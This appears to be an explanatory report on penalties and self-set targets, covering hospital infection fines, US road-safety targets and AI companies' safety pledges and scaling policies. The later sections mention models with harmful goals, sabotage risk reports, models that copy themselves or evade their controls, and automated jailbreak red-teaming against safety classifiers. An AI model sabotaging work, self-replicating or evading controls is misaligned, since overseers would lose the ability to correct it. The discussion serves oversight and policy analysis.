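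Researchers disagree about whether the fine has made hospitals safer. *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures* (Gai, 2025) compared infections after two operations that count toward the score, colon surgery and abdominal hysterectomy, with infections after operations that do not. Its main analysis, which covered 2012 to 2015, found no significant effect. For colon surgery, the estimates are consistent with a reduction of at most about eight infections per 1,000 patients. However, the study relied on billing codes, which identify these infections poorly, and its comparison would miss any improvement that surgeons made across all their operations.

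One earlier study Gai reviews compared hospitals just above and just below the cutoff, which should be nearly alike apart from the fine, and found no significant improvement among those fined. This method tests the effect of being fined but cannot detect the effect of the threat, which both groups faced. Another, a 2024 study of 2,896 hospitals, found significant reductions after the program began, but had little earlier data to show the existing trend.

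Surgeons in Michigan already shared a clinical registry that was separate from Medicare's bills, so its data provide a useful check. Sheetz and colleagues used the data for 2010 to 2018 and found no improvement beyond existing trends, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program is not associated with additional patient safety improvement*. Results from one state are not conclusive, but most of the evidence suggests that fines of more than $300 million a year have done little to improve safety.

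One possible reason is that hospitals cannot easily connect the fine with their own performance. *Measurement matters* (Vsevolozhskaya, Manz and colleagues, 2021) used discharge records from 14 states to test how changes in the scoring method affected the penalties. Gai summarizes the result as showing that recalculated measures drove the penalties more than changes in patient harm did. *Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* (Serpa, Gemeinhardt and colleagues, 2024) studied 3,117 hospitals and found that major teaching hospitals that served many poor patients were twice as likely to be penalized as hospitals with neither characteristic. These teaching hospitals may provide worse care, but they may also treat sicker patients or look harder for infections.

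An older Medicare penalty shows how honest hospitals can lose out. In October 2008 Medicare stopped paying for treating certain infections that patients caught in hospital. It still paid if the patient had arrived with the infection, and the hospital itself recorded whether that was so. *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, by Bastani, Goh and Bayati, estimates that about 18.5 percent of the infections billed as present on admission had really begun in the hospital. That was more than 10,000 cases a year, for which Medicare paid about $200 million.

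They compared states with different rules. Some states required detailed infection reports and follow-up investigations, and could audit hospitals on site. Hospitals in those states should have caused fewer infections, because their care was better by most measures, and detected more of the infections that patients brought with them. But the billing records contradicted these expectations, which suggested that hospitals in the less strict states were relabeling their own infections or failing to report them.

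Bastani and colleagues do not claim that the hospitals were lying, since a nurse's note can fail to reach the person who prepares the bill. A review of 80 records in Michigan found frequent misreporting, but federal inspectors who read a few hundred records nationally found very little. The newer fine is based mostly on chart reports instead of bills, so the 18.5 percent estimate does not directly apply to it. But hospitals still supply those reports themselves, and a hospital that misses an infection is less likely to be fined.

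### Road-safety targets that allowed more deaths

American states could choose their own road-safety targets, unlike the hospitals that Medicare fined under a standard they could not choose. Under a rule that the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) issued in 2016, every state sets five targets a year, for the number and rate of deaths, the number and rate of serious injuries, and harm to people walking or cycling. The regulation, as copied in CustomsMobile's *Establishment of performance targets*, requires targets to represent "performance outcomes anticipated" for the coming year, which makes them closer to forecasts than to promises.

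Many states forecast that road safety would get worse. Streetsblog USA's *States Aren't Even Trying to Reduce Traffic Deaths* (2019) reported that Michigan's target allowed 50 more deaths, Virginia's 61 and Arizona's 106. Its *A Third of States Aren't Even Trying to Reduce Non-Driver Deaths* (2020) reported that about a third of states set targets that allowed more deaths and serious injuries among pedestrians and cyclists, and that many of them met those targets.

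The penalty for missing a target was mild. FHWA's *National Performance Management Measures* (2016) required states that missed their targets to spend part of their federal safety money on safety projects. States that met their targets could use some of that money for other purposes, as Roll Call's *In infrastructure law, a stronger emphasis on highway safety* (2022) explains. A state that missed its targets lost no money, but it lost some freedom in how to spend it and had to submit a plan.

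The penalty also came late. A state that missed its 2022 targets faced the spending restriction from October 2024 to September 2025, according to FHWA's *Safety Performance Targets Timeline*.

To pass, a state must meet its target or do better than its baseline on at least four of the five measures. WSDOT, Washington State's transport department, explains that FHWA added the baseline option to avoid punishing states for setting ambitious targets. The option protects an ambitious state when deaths are falling, but not when they are rising. Three invented states, each with an average of 1,000 deaths a year at the baseline, illustrate this.

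| State | Target | Actual average | Result on this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, deaths falling | 900 | 980 | Passes, because 980 is below the baseline |
| Ambitious, deaths rising | 900 | 1,030 | Fails |
| Cautious, deaths rising | 1,050 | 1,030 | Passes, because 1,030 is below the target |

The last two states have the same number of deaths. A highway official who expects a bad year can avoid the penalty by setting the target to match.

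Five-year averages give officials even less reason to aim high. For the 2022 targets, FHWA compared the average for 2018 to 2022 with the baseline average for 2016 to 2020. The two periods share three years, so the result depends only on whether 2021 and 2022 together were better than 2016 and 2017. States reported their targets in August 2021, when most of that year was over. Averaging reduces the effect of chance, but a state then needs 50 fewer deaths in one year to lower its average by ten.

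Removing the penalty would not have fixed the targets. States also set targets for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which attached no financial incentive to them. GAO's *Traffic Safety* (2019) found that states missed most of their NHTSA targets for deaths between 2014 and 2017. In 2015, only three of 52 jurisdictions (the 50 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico) met their target for pedestrian deaths. Nearly half of the 52 did not provide the required progress report on their latest set of targets.

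The 2021 infrastructure law added a requirement that the targets states send to NHTSA show "constant or improved performance". NHTSA put this into effect in February 2023. For the three measures that both agencies use, the targets must also match those sent to FHWA, so the ban on worsening targets also applies in FHWA's system, which has the penalty. The government suspended the matching requirement for fiscal 2025 only. FHWA proposed a similar ban in its own rule, but AASHTO, the association of state highway officials, objected that Congress had not given FHWA the authority.

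States can therefore no longer plan for more deaths on those measures, but "constant" still lets them plan for no improvement.

### What to punish, and who should count

The English ambulance services had a target for years before a penalty made them treat it as urgent, so abolishing penalties would probably lose some real improvement. But raising them is risky if the people penalised also produce the figures. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) reports that Bastani and colleagues prefer more mandatory reporting and targeted audits to larger fines. They found much less evidence of misreporting in states that required detailed reports.

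Suppose a hospital can avoid a $1 million fine by hiding infections. If auditors have a one in 20 chance of catching it, the penalty for a false report must be more than about $20 million for hiding infections to lose money on average. If the chance is one in two, the penalty only has to exceed $2 million. Doubling the fine for infections without auditing more would double the reward for hiding them, so a government that wants a stronger penalty should usually pay for more auditing first.

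How the penalty is structured also matters. Under Medicare's rule, a hospital barely inside the worst quarter loses the same 1 percent as the worst hospital. A single infection may therefore decide whether a hospital near the cutoff is penalized, and the goal-setting experiments found that people who had fallen just short were especially likely to cheat. Researchers whom Gai cites have proposed graduated fines instead. If each extra infection raised the fine slightly, hospitals would save little by hiding any one case, and even the worst hospitals would benefit from improving.

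Accurate figures would not have protected the English eye patients, because the target did not measure the harm they suffered. Bevan and Hood recommend unannounced visits as well as data audits, partly because staff often tip inspectors off about problems that don't appear in the statistics. They also suggest leaving managers unsure exactly what inspectors will measure and when, just as drivers may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is on. Officials can answer any complaint from managers that this is unfair by publishing the procedure in advance and all the results afterwards, while keeping the date and the sample secret.

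The evidence best supports moderate, graduated penalties for measured harm, with independent checks on the count and much heavier penalties for falsifying it. None of the programs described here combined all of these, so how well they would work together is partly a guess. An audit would not have done much about the American road targets, because a state could set a target that allowed for more deaths, report every death accurately, and still pass. If missing a target brings a penalty, someone other than the party facing the penalty has to set the target.

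## Did AI companies keep their early safety pledges?

AI companies kept some of their early safety pledges, but most of those only partly. OpenAI apparently never gave its long-term safety team the computing power it had promised. On average, the sixteen companies that made commitments to the White House could show that they had done about half of what they promised. A month after the deadline for a pledge made in Seoul, only a little over half of the signatories had published the safety framework they had promised. None of the companies had promised to keep harm below a set level, so even perfect compliance would not have shown that AI was safe.

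### An alarm without a count

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, declared in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing. The heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, also signed.

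The 2023 statement differed from the earlier alarms because the harm it warned of had not happened. Bhopal and Three Mile Island were accidents, and the 1999 report on medical errors estimated deaths. The statement fits only part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It drew attention to a possible harm, and the public and politicians read it on the same day, but the harm had no identifiable place or victims. The companies' own leaders were among those giving the warning, so the companies had also known about the danger before the public did.

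In the following months, companies promised money, tests, documents and restraint. Nobody could promise to halve the risk of extinction by 2028, because nobody had a baseline, and a year in which humanity survives is little evidence that the risk has fallen.

### Twenty percent of what?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the clearest numerical pledge in July 2023. It set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power of the specialized chips that train and run AI models. Because the pledge covered resources rather than results, OpenAI could have kept it in full and still not known how to control such a system, but someone with access to the company's records could at least check whether it had provided the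 compute.

The words "to date" seem to set the baseline at July 2023. But the South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the computing power "it has secured over the next four years", which readers could easily take to include chips the company had not yet bought. The team was not sure how to count the 20 percent. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a person familiar with the team's work who said nobody had set clear metrics. The promise could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

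Suppose a company has 1,000 chips when it makes this promise, and the number doubles every year, reaching 8,000 in the fourth year. A chip-year is one chip running for a year.

| Reading of the promise | Chips in the first year | Chips in the fourth year | Total chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all chips, including later purchases | 200 | 1,600 | 3,000 |
| 20% of the original chips every year | 200 | 200 | 800 |
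| 5% of the original chips every year | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| 1% of the original chips for three years, then 17% | 10 | 170 | 200 |

The most generous reading gives the team 15 times as much computing power as either of the last two. The company would have 15,000 chip-years in total over the period, so "20 percent" comes to 1.3 percent of its computing power on either of those two readings.

In May 2024 both leaders of the team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI. The company disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved its members to other work. Kahn then reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller share through the ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. When researchers asked for extra chips between budget meetings,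 senior managers routinely refused.

All six sources were anonymous and said they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Five said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and the staff forced Altman's return, while one said the team had been short of chips from the start. But Leike had already written publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", which supports the sources' main claim. They also said that Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to get it more chips. A pledge that depends on one senior person is fragile, as the invented hospital's target is after its director leaves.

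OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had earlier answered Leike's general criticism in a post on X. They wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work" and described an approach that emphasized testing models under development over theoretical work about future ones. That is a reason to change how a company does safety research, but it doesn't explain why the team had received so little while the original plan was still in force.

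OpenAI seems to have dropped the pledge, although the wording was loose enough that outsiders could not prove it from the company's total spending. OpenAI could cite the last row of the table in its defense, because four years from July 2023 had not passed and it had promised the computing power to the problem, not to one team. That defense is weak, because a company that meant to deliver most of the chips in the fourth year would have had little reason to disband the team in the first.

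### Thirty questions for 16 companies

The White House announced its own set of pledges in July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined a year later. The companies made eight commitments, including testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. (Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's permission.) The commitments had no deadlines and were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force. They remained in place after a later administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI.

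Unusually, the promise's scope widened within two months. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that stayed slightly behind its competitors might have had no obligations. The September version covered any model more powerful than the same company's previous best, which made the promise harder to avoid, at least for companies that were behind.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. One was whether a company had a program to detect insiders who might steal model weights. Two researchers separately answered all 30 questions for each of the 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The whole team then discussed the answers the two disagreed on.

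OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent. Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. Apple, which had signed only five months earlier, came last with 13 percent. The average was 53 percent. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety.

Some of the points were easy to get. The commitment to label AI-generated audio and images had the highest average score, 92 percent, but half of the companies made no models that produce either and got the full four points anyway. Apple earned four points on all 30 questions combined. Without this commitment, the average for all companies falls from 53 to about 47 percent. Every company also got a point for joining a forum that shares safety practices, because all 16 belonged to the same government consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic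 got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let federal testers examine their models.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another. The entire difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which scores 100 percent in a table but is listed in the text among 11 companies that scored zero. The text also describes Anthropic as the only company with a program against insider threats, so 17 percent is probably correct.

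The two researchers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76 percent. The study calls this substantial, but two people awarding points at random at the same average rate would agree about half the time, so the first round of scoring was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording. One commitment was to "protecting children", without saying how much protection was enough. The study gave companies credit for helpful steps even where their other conduct worked against them. Meta got that point for working with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

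A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its word, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its weights well but not say how, since the details could help a thief, so the low score for security may partly reflect secrecy. The 34 percent score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is harder to excuse, because a reward attracts reports only if outsiders know about it.

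The scores cannot show what the pledge itself achieved. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies' practices from before July 2023, and they suspect that the first seven signatories scored higher partly because their existing practices already fitted the commitments. The same doubt applies to the EPA's program on toxic chemicals. A company could also get a full score for testing by looking for the listed dangers, even if it did not fix what it found.

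Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would count as success, fit each company's business, and require a public report, for example after six months. This would have taken the companies little effort. Anthropic already had a web page that listed its commitments and what it had done about each. Outsiders can dispute what such a page says, though it is not an audit.

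### A deadline in Seoul

The next major pledge came at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their most capable models. The UK government announced that each framework would state when a severe risk would become "intolerable" unless the company reduced it enough. If nothing could keep the risk below that level, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies were to publish the frameworks before the next summit, in France. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), gives the deadline as February 10, 2025.

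This pledge combined a process target, publishing a document, with a threshold beyond which a company would refuse to build a model. Each company would choose its own threshold, with advice from governments "as appropriate". American states also chose their own road-safety targets, and many set targets that assumed deaths would rise.

The number of signatories later rose to 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracked what they published. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed seven signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, NVIDIA, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on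 its devices.

That leaves 11 of the 20, or 55 percent, with the kind of framework they had promised. Ten of them were among the original 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The list dates from a month after the February 10 deadline, so a few of these companies could have published late. NVIDIA certainly did. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, it was no longer on the list of companies without a framework, but the other six still were.

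A company could publish a framework without keeping its whole pledge. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that most of the original signatories had fallen short on at least one part. It named Meta and xAI, which had published frameworks, and Mistral, which had not. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter conduct by AI companies and may have read the pledge strictly. METR warned that including a document in its list did not mean endorsing it.

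The pledge also did not require companies to quantify risk. A company could write that it would be intolerable for a model to give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, without estimating how many deaths that might cause or how likely they were. All 20 frameworks could therefore have met the deadline without including a numerical limit on risk. Each could also have defined intolerable risk differently, and companies might later revise some of those definitions. METR's list shows which companies published a framework, but not how many of them estimated the probability of a disaster.

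At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 countries promised to work on that problem by developing shared thresholds for severe AI risks, including AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. By the time the companies' frameworks were due, governments had turned to other subjects. France renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit and concentrated on investment and economic opportunity. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, reports that people presented the companies' safety frameworks in hotels around Paris, away from the summit. This fits the pattern Downs described, although public interest faded faster than usual, within nine months of the promise. Companies that arrived without a framework faced no formal penalty and little attention.

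### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted another meeting, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed it. Mistral was one of the six companies that had not published a Seoul framework by the end of 2025.

The Paris Call has no deadlines, no numerical limits and no shared definition of intolerable risk. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text, in which developers promise to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of. They also promise to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows little outside testing could argue that it already complies. Governments and companies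 also promise to share information about serious incidents, but commit only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

The most concrete promise is that developers will have a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. An inspector could check whether a shutdown mechanism exists and works. But the text does not require a company to use it at any particular level of danger, so, unlike the Seoul promise, this one does not set a threshold.

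Published versions of the Paris declaration differ in their signatories and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies. The Dutch version, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one of the companies, Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the declaration was open to new endorsements, which accounts for the extra countries. The Dutch text and the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list "verification" among urgent priorities, but the Canadian text does not. The difference in wording is small, but anyone who wants to check the pledge in a few years will need to know which text the companies signed.

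In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Macron defended the agreement as a joint response to "real risks to our collective security". By his account, the participants had agreed on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, responded that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Other safety organizations backed it, including SaferAI and LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded after signing the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk.

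CeSIA is right about enforcement, since the text has no penalty and very little that a company could clearly violate. The best argument for the Paris Call is that companies can cooperate usefully in some ways without a numerical target. If one company discovers that its model has evaded its controls, a quick warning to the others could prevent harm even if nobody has agreed on an acceptable level of risk. But a warning system works only among its members, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The US Treasury secretary did join the discussions, and Google and Meta had both signed the stricter pledge in Seoul.

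## What did Anthropic and OpenAI do as their own thresholds came close?

Both companies added safeguards as their models approached the thresholds, and kept developing more capable models. Anthropic repeatedly rewrote its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, then announced in November that it had met the latest version of the threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model might have reached the highest danger level in its framework. The company paused part of the work and released the model less than four weeks later.

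### Anthropic's original rule

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI, describes it as the first safety framework of its kind. Under the policy, if a model reached a certain ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If it could not put them in place in time, it would pause. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. The invented hospital would be in a similar position if it promised to close a ward at three infections without deciding what staff must do before it could reopen.

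The policy did lead to new safeguards in May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3. These safeguards include classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic (2026) explains that it has sometimes applied the safeguards as a precaution because it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

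Also in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security requirements. The standard already made an exception for highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, whom the company did not have to stop, and the change extended that exception to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it in the same month it first had to meet the standard.

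### Three days late

Anthropic's first policy required tests for dangerous abilities at least every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late. It disclosed the delay when it published version 2.0 of the policy that October, and extended the interval to six months.

Anthropic said that the extra three days had allowed its teams to test better, and that the three-month schedule led to rushed work. Testers have to work hard to bring out a model's full abilities, so a hurried test can make a dangerous model look safe. But a one-week grace period would have covered the overrun, and the new six-month interval doubled the time a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. An ability that doubled every four months would grow by 68 percent in three months and by 183 percent in six. A separate rule limited the effect by requiring new tests whenever *effective compute*, which combines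 computing power with improvements in algorithms, had grown fourfold.

Anthropic reported three other shortfalls. It had replaced some tests of autonomous work without updating the policy, and it had run some tests without basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Tests were also supposed to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below a threshold, but in one area Anthropic had not designed them to do this. It said that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence, and version 2.0 of the policy replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement.

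Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It deserves credit for publishing them, since an outsider could hardly have discovered a three-day delay. In two of the four cases, however, it responded by relaxing the rule it had broken.

Version 2.0 also weakened a threshold. The first policy would have required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. Version 2.0 instead required only more tests and faster preparation at that point. Anthropic had concluded that the abilities it originally described did not justify ASL-3.

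### A threshold in five versions

Anthropic worries about AI that speeds up AI research, because every other danger could then arrive faster than people can prepare. It added a threshold for this in October 2024 and has changed the threshold four times since.

| Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Lower level: AI that can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher. Upper level: AI that dramatically accelerates progress |
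| February 2026 | AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same, but Anthropic specifies that it means progress in AI abilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubled pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI |

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the lower of the two levels. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to publish an "affirmative case", an argument that it had identified the main dangers from a model with harmful goals and dealt with them. On February 10, two weeks before dropping the level, Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed it. It added that ruling out a crossing with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more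 subjective judgments than it would like.

Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for its most capable models, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the same day as the determination. But it no longer had to make an affirmative case once a model could do a junior researcher's job.

The later changes deal with a real difficulty in defining a doubled pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year:

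One normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective compute

Two normal years in one: 9 × 9 = 81 times

Each year's progress multiplies the last, so the doubled pace is 81, not 18. Doubling researchers' productivity might fall well short of that. If they spend most of their time waiting for chips to finish an experiment, writing the code twice as fast will not help much.

In July Anthropic also decided, in version 3.4, that AI does not meet the threshold if it only prevents a slowdown. Suppose the best models gained ten points a year on some scale before AI contributed much to research. Good ideas then become harder to find, and the gain would fall to five points without AI, but AI keeps it at ten. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise be, but this does not count. The pace would have to reach 20 points a year, because it must be at least double both the expected rate without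 AI and the fastest sustained rate in the past.

Anthropic's reason is that a steady pace is not the start of runaway acceleration, which the threshold is supposed to detect. The logic is sound, but the decision ruled out one way of crossing the threshold when the company was close to it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, a week after the new version took effect.

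### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that language. It divided the old commitments into plans that Anthropic would carry out whatever its competitors did, and recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic said it could not promise to follow alone.

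Anthropic's plans include keeping ASL-3 protections, and its recommendations include security strong enough to stop most attempts by governments to steal a model. Anthropic also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals and a Risk Report due every three to six months. According to Williams and Freund, it removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks, along with references to cyberattacks, without explaining why.

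Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. It says that if one careful company stops while the rest continue, the most careless will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. That might be true, but it depends on how careless the other developers are, and Anthropic would also lose money by stopping.

The company's other reasons were that its tests could not provide clear enough evidence of a crossed threshold to persuade governments to act, and that American politics had turned against regulation. It also said that some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. RAND, a research institute, had described its highest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this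 would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he admitted that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. He thinks rigid promises are risky in a field that changes so quickly, because a company may spend its effort on a safeguard that no longer matters. In his view, people should resist changes to a policy only when the reasons for them are bad.

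Critics were more concerned about what people had believed than about the company's right to revise its policy. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Others objected that Risk Reports only inform the public of a danger and cannot stop a company that wants to continue.

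Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more favorable. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They also welcomed the Risk Reports, which cover models the company uses internally as well as those it sells. But they thought a real pause would have sent a stronger message than any report could, and they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting. They suggested promises Anthropic could still have made on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

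One argument for the rewrite was that a company has a reason not to declare that it has crossed a threshold when doing so triggers demanding requirements. If an announcement would stop a company's main product for six months, the people who interpret the test results will be under pressure to find them inconclusive. The English hospitals that misreported their waiting times were under similar pressure. Less demanding requirements reduce this pressure, but a threshold that requires nothing of the company protects no one. Independent checks on the test results would have been another way to address the problem.

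The February change partly meets the standards for an honest revision. Anthropic published its reasons and kept the old versions online. The policy requires the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The evidence that governments were slow to act came from outside Anthropic. The timing is the weakest part, because the company made the change when it could barely rule out having crossed one of the thresholds.

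### What if a rival does not stop?

The promise to pause had always been conditional. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Version 2.0, in 2024, widened this exception considerably. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic could then lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation if that happened.

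OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has a similar clause with more conditions. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable protection. It must first confirm that the rival has done so, judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

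Two companies with clauses like these can release each other from their promises. Suppose companies A and B both promise to stop at the same threshold unless the other is about to pass it without safeguards. A hears that B is training a large model and decides that B is about to pass the threshold. A then relaxes its own rule, which gives B a good reason to do the same. Neither has broken its promise, though both may have preferred to stop. OpenAI's clause is harder to trigger because it requires an actual release, whereas Anthropic's required only a forecast about a competitor whose plans were secret.

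Since February 2026 Anthropic's clauses have worked in the opposite direction, starting with weaker obligations and adding stronger ones in certain situations. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the AI-research threshold. If it is about to build such a model and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon do so, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match their safety and delay until it does. It must also make a significant effort to adopt any much better safeguard that a rival has introduced at a reasonable cost, though it need not delay for this.

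Anthropic is more candid in the new version, but the situations it describes may never arise. The first requires Anthropic to have a clear lead, which is unlikely while OpenAI is releasing models as strong as Astra. The second requires every relevant competitor to behave well, so one careless company would cancel the obligation. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether a clause applies.

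### How did the dated goals turn out?

The Frontier Safety Roadmap resembles the hospital targets more than anything else the AI companies have published, because its goals have dates and somebody reports the results. Anthropic calls them public goals, not hard commitments. Anthropic (2026) logs every change, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording. The table lists the main goals after the last logged changes, on October 19, 2026.

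| Goal | Original date | Changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | None | Two begun by April 2 |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | None | Finished March 29 |
| First phase of a highly secure research environment | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30 | "Broadly achieved", by Anthropic's account |
| Prototype to verify which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Later renamed | Met |
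| Proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | None | Recorded as met on July 8 |
| Checks that Claude follows its constitution | October 1, 2026 | Reworded in July | Partly done, retired October 19 |
| Automated search for ways around safeguards | January 1, 2027 | None | Met October 6, 2026 |
| Automated investigation of attacks | January 1, 2027 | None | Not yet due |
| Monitoring of all critical AI development | January 1, 2027 | None | Not yet due |
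| Broad improvement in security | July 1, 2027 | Two areas added | Not yet due |

Anthropic closed seven of these goals. It met five on time or within about a week, one after a long extension, and one only partly. That is a better record than most of the road-death targets had, but these goals were much easier to control because nearly all were process targets, such as writing a report or building a prototype.

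The goal for red-teaming, which means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses, came closest to measuring a result. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards, and it wanted an internal method that could do at least as well as all of them together. It tested an automated system on eight questions about biological weapons, against three generations of classifiers. In the 24 resulting comparisons, the system beat the best human entry 23 times and matched it once. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the people had weeks or months.

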